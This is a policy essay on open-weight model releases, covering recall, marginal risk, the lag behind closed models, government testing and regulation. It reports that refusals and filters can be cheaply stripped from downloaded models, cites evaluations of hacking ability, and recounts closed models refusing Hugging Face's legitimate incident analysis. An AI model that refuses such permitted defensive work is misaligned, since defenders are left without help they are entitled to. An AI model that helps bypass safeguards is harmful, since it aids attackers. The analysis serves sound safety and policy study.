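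Some developers combine testing with a gradual release. Z.ai first let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Until then, the company held the only copies and could still have changed or withheld the model. But partners who only use a model as supplied can't discover what fine-tuning would add, so a gradual release can supplement a worst-case test but not replace it.

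Even a thorough test of this kind gives only a lower bound on what attackers may achieve. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training data was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, their agents used simple tools, and they didn't try training the model further on the documents that had been filtered out. An attacker who works on gpt-oss in 2027 could have better agent software, cheaper computing and newer models to write the training examples. If that attacker gets a more dangerous result than OpenAI did, OpenAI can't withdraw the model. Users were downloading it more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

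## Does publishing weights undo pre-release control? The argument, premise by premise

OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss if an attacker gets more out of it than the company's own tests did. Some people conclude from such cases that testing a model before release is pointless if the developer then publishes the weights. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whoever approves a model after a test usually assumes that its safeguards will stay in place and that the developer will keep supervising its use.
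2. Anyone who holds the weights can discard both.
3. Nobody can recall the copies.
4. The weights give people something dangerous that they couldn't already get.

Tests have shown that people can skip the filters on a downloaded model and cheaply remove its refusals, although filtering the training data may be a more durable safeguard. The other premises need more qualification.

### What an approval assumes

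Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company says Fable 5's safeguards keep it from giving attackers any such unique abilities. Anyone who accepted that reasoning was approving the model together with its classifiers, and that approval wouldn't cover the weights alone.

But testers can also examine what the model could do without safeguards, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. If the model can do little harm without them, the decision to publish doesn't depend on the safeguards, and the argument fails for that model. If it is dangerous, the testers can advise the developer to offer it only as a service. So testing before publication can still be useful, but the results about capability matter much more than the results about refusals and filters.

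Even a good capability test may soon be out of date. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, this extra training more than doubled the scores on tests of exploiting flaws, and the ability "developed faster than we expected". Another group with enough skill and computing power might have achieved some of this improvement using the published weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI had not tried to train the model further or remove its refusals, so its results were a lower bound on what people could do with the weights.

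### Eighteen days with a published twin

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a useful test of whether recall matters. If another American company had published the weights of an identical model on 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched, others would have had complete copies within hours. Those copies would have lacked the classifiers, making them closer to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department orders both companies to keep foreigners from using their models. Anthropic switches off Fable 5 for everyone. The other company takes the files off its website, but after three days there are copies on computers it can't reach, many of them abroad. The order might not apply to the twin, because American export rules generally don't cover software that its owner has published without restrictions. Suppose 1,000 people had downloaded it and 99% deleted it when asked. Ten would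 still have it, and any of them could post it again.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trains a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The twin's developer could do the same and publish the classifier, and a careful hospital or software company might install it. Someone planning an attack wouldn't install it, and wouldn't need Amazon's technique either, because it bypasses protections that a downloaded copy doesn't have to run. When the government lifts its controls on 30 June, Fable 5 returns with a new safeguard, while the twin has been in use the whole time in its original form.

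The twin's honest users would have been better off than Anthropic's customers, who lost a tool for almost three weeks. The flaw Amazon reported also appears to have been minor, so being unable to recall the twin might have done little harm. But the developer and the government would have been just as powerless if the researchers had found something much worse.

### Delisting, licences and hardware

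Websites can delist a model, which would have some effect because many people get open-weight models from Hugging Face or use them through a hosting company. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as companies that can offer such models to customers. A government could cut off many casual users by giving orders to a handful of firms. But someone who already has the files doesn't need a host and can share them by torrent, as people did with LLaMA.

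Licences restrain companies, as LLaMA's did. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A stricter licence could limit how a bank uses a model, but it would not stop criminals from using the model to attack the bank.

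Even with companies, a licence works only if somebody can find out who is using the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of 20 November, found that Chinese open-weight models were already common across the American economy but much of this use was hard to track. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials were considering a rule to make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites.

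The cost of hardware is a better reply. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts the size of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 at 700 billion weights, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. At the higher figure and one byte per weight, the format CAISI used, the files take up 700 GB. An Nvidia H200, one of the processors CAISI ran the model on, has 141 GB of memory. Five could barely hold the weights, so a user would probably rent a server with eight. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the server would cost $24 an hour, or about $10,400 for the 18 days of the suspension.

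That would deter most hobbyists, but a criminal group could earn it back with a single ransom. The barrier is also temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics processors match the frontier's performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). High hardware costs can limit how many people use a copy at first, but the developer still can't take it back.

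### What publication adds to existing risk

A model that nobody can recall is a problem only if it adds to the danger already posed by existing models and other tools. This added danger is called marginal risk, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made it central to this debate. The researchers propose that analysts describe a specific threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence that open models make things worse. They also want analysts to assess how easily people could defend against the new risk, and to state their assumptions. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found the research of the time too weak to establish the marginal risk.

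Suppose 10 of 100 criminal groups can break into a certain kind of network with existing tools, and 12 could do so with a newly published model. The release adds two successful groups. Counting only the added groups is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can hide a trend. If each of five releases adds two more groups, the number doubles from 10 to 20, although no release raised it by more than a fifth. A government that looked only at the latest release might never find a reason to act.

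The result also depends on what counts as already available. A closed model may have had the same ability for months, but its users face classifiers, monitoring and the loss of their accounts. An open-weight model of equal ability gives attackers who couldn't get past these safeguards an ability they didn't have before. Comparing the scores of the two models when both are tested without safeguards would not show this difference.

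The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was a case of low marginal risk, since the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Kimi K3, a stronger model, still fell far short of the frontier that July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested whether it could build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

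GLM-5.3 is more worrying. In October, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A published fix shows where the flaw is, so an attacker can exploit it before users are protected. A skilled human can do this too, and the result doesn't establish how much the model lowered the cost. But GLM-5.3's weights were already public, so Z.ai had no way to stop people from using the model like this.

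In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The report is evidence that attackers want such tools, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, because the attackers might have carried out the attack without them.

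The premise that publication adds danger is therefore probably false for most open-weight releases, which let people do little that they couldn't do already. It is more likely true of a model that is clearly better at something harmful than every earlier open-weight model, as GLM-5.3 appears to be at hacking.

### How far open-weight models lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January. The gap on its index, which combines the results of many tests, was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month lag leaves defenders much less time to prepare than a lag of years would.

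AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. The institute tested two Chinese models in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier, so its lag on that test was more than seven months. In 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

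The estimates vary widely, even for the same model.

| Who measured | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on tests it selected | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
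| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ because they come from different sets of tests. CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results and included tests that were not public. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, and they have an interest in reporting the ones their models do well on. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also says that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

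Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.3 need the same caution. In Z.ai's tests, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were better at developing attacks, which suggests that GLM-5.3 is very close to the frontier, but Epoch AI measured it as half a year behind.

AISI also warns that the lag it measured in the past can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the two Chinese models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only hacking, so the result doesn't indicate how soon open-weight models will gain dangerous abilities in biology.

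### Government tests of models that are already public

Most of these government results come from tests that needed no agreement with the developer. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish what it found. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models that year, Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 that summer. To compare GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek models, it downloaded the weights of each from Hugging Face and ran them on rented servers. It checked its set-up by reproducing some of the scores Z.ai had reported.

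Kimi K3 is an exception. The British and American testers published their joint assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a service but four days before it planned to release the weights. They ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Moonshot was not obliged to wait for the assessment or act on it.

A government has more freedom when it tests a downloaded model than a closed one, because the developer can't limit the testing time, refuse permission to fine-tune, or edit the report. CAISI's pause in public reports, which began in June, evidently didn't cover all work on Chinese models, since the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July.

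The findings can be more specific than a developer might like. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But CAISI also gave it ten tasks that required developing an attack with software tools, without describing the purpose as malicious, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models.

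These tests come too late to change the decision to publish. The results can still help a company decide whether to use the model, help security staff decide what to defend against, and give a government evidence for its next decision. CAISI could make better use of its freedom by also testing altered copies of the model, since an attacker would probably use one.

### What a 30-day test is worth

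Under Executive Order 14409, the government can get a model up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners do. Suppose an American company has finished a closed model, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in four months (about 122 days), whatever the company does. Without a government test, the company's partners have 122 days to use the new model to find and repair weaknesses. If the government tests it first for the full 30 days, they have 92 days, about a quarter less. If the open-weight model were seven months away (about 213 days), the test would use up about a seventh of their time.

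The partners would lose little or no time if the competitor depends on distillation, because a developer that needs the closed model's answers can't start collecting them until it has access. A 30-day delay in the release would therefore delay the open-weight version too.

Whether the test is worth it depends on what the government does with the results. If it learns that the model is especially good at breaking into one kind of hospital software, it can warn the software's maker at once, and the remaining 92 days may be more useful than 122 would have been without the warning. When testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, they also have reason to expect that, some months later, people will be able to download a model with a similar ability and run it without filters.

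For an open-weight model, those 30 days would be the government's last chance to influence what people can get. A Chinese developer has no reason to give the US government that time. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so even a perfect American test would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### What open weights are good for

Open weights also make AI easier to study. Researchers needed access to weights to find out how easily fine-tuning removes refusals and whether filtering training data can prevent it. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its research on how models work. A developer can give outsiders similar access to a closed model, but the developer chooses who gets access and can revoke it.

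Companies have more practical reasons. A hospital or law firm can run a copy of an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential records to anyone. It can also adapt the model to its work, and the developer can't change or discontinue that copy. Anthropic's customers had no copy of their own when Fable 5 became unavailable in June.

Open-weight models are also often cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Any company with suitable servers can offer an open-weight model, so hosts compete on price. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would do the most harm to companies that can't afford the leading American models. It cites an estimate by the venture capital firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups that use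 open models depend on Chinese ones.

The best-known example of open-weight models' value for defence came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* (Afonin, 2026) describes how the company wanted to use AI to analyse a record of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruders had done. This meant showing the model real attack commands and working malicious code. The closed models it tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so none of the stolen passwords in the record had to leave the company. It finished the analysis in hours, when it would otherwise have taken days.

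Afonin points out that GLM-5.2 was useful here because it would work on attacks, which CAISI reported as a weakness. This is a strong argument for giving defenders a capable model with few restrictions, but a weaker one for giving everyone such a model, because a developer could give vetted security teams a version of a closed model that refuses less. But a team would need that access before an attack, and a small company might never qualify. Sending the record to an outside service would also expose the passwords to another company.

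Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Both men have a point, because a model can speed up the investigation of an attack but doesn't update the hospital's old computers.

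### Rules for publishing weights

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. It recommended collecting and evaluating evidence of risks, and being ready to act if the risks grew. This was reasonable when there was little evidence of marginal risk, and it preserved the benefits of open weights. Its weakness is that the monitors have to recognise a dangerous model before its developer publishes it. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the kind of monitoring NTIA recommended, but most begin after the models are published.

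Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models don't have to prepare some technical documents if they publish the weights and other basic information under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers have to test them and reduce the risks whether or not the weights are public. This limit is sensible because publication doesn't make a powerful model less dangerous. However, the law leaves the decision to publish with the developer.

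Executive Order 14409 never mentions weights. Its sequence, in which the government gets access before trusted partners do, suits a closed model, whose developer can widen access gradually. But the Federal Register text lists "publication" among the activities for which section 3 creates no licensing requirement, so officials can't use that section to require a permit for publishing weights.

The unpublished framework that followed reportedly leaves out open models. Only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them for testing, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an account of the American reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved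 sharply.

The exemption makes some sense while American open-weight models trail closed ones, because a review would delay them while their Chinese competitors went ahead. But it exempts the releases that nobody can reverse. If officials wait for a sharp improvement before acting, they need to learn of it before the weights are public, and the exemption removes the routine test that would detect it.

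The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests a way to get both the tests and the competition. American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The plan depends on models that are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe to publish, and the institute acknowledges that this range may be narrow.

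Developers can also announce a model before releasing its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. According to Axios, the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August. The company also said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones. Two weeks is enough time to correct an obvious mistake in the model, but often not enough for software makers to fix the flaws it finds and for users to install the updates. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require lasting registration for their most capable hacking models.

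### Preparing during the lag

Governments can't make foreign developers delay publication, but they can help defenders use the months before an open-weight model catches up. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for those with access to the best closed models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to put basic protections in place and to use AI in their defence.

The less noticed parts of Executive Order 14409 do something similar. Section 2 calls for a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These measures would help defend against a published model, a stolen one or a human hacker, and they don't depend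 on anyone agreeing to withhold weights.

The Firefox result shows how such a programme could fail. If a developer publishes a repair weeks before users receive it, finding more flaws may give attackers more to exploit. Software makers would need to shorten that delay, and hospitals would need staff who can install updates without interrupting care. Preparing for biological weapons is harder, because new vaccines and better disease surveillance can take years, much longer than a lag of several months.
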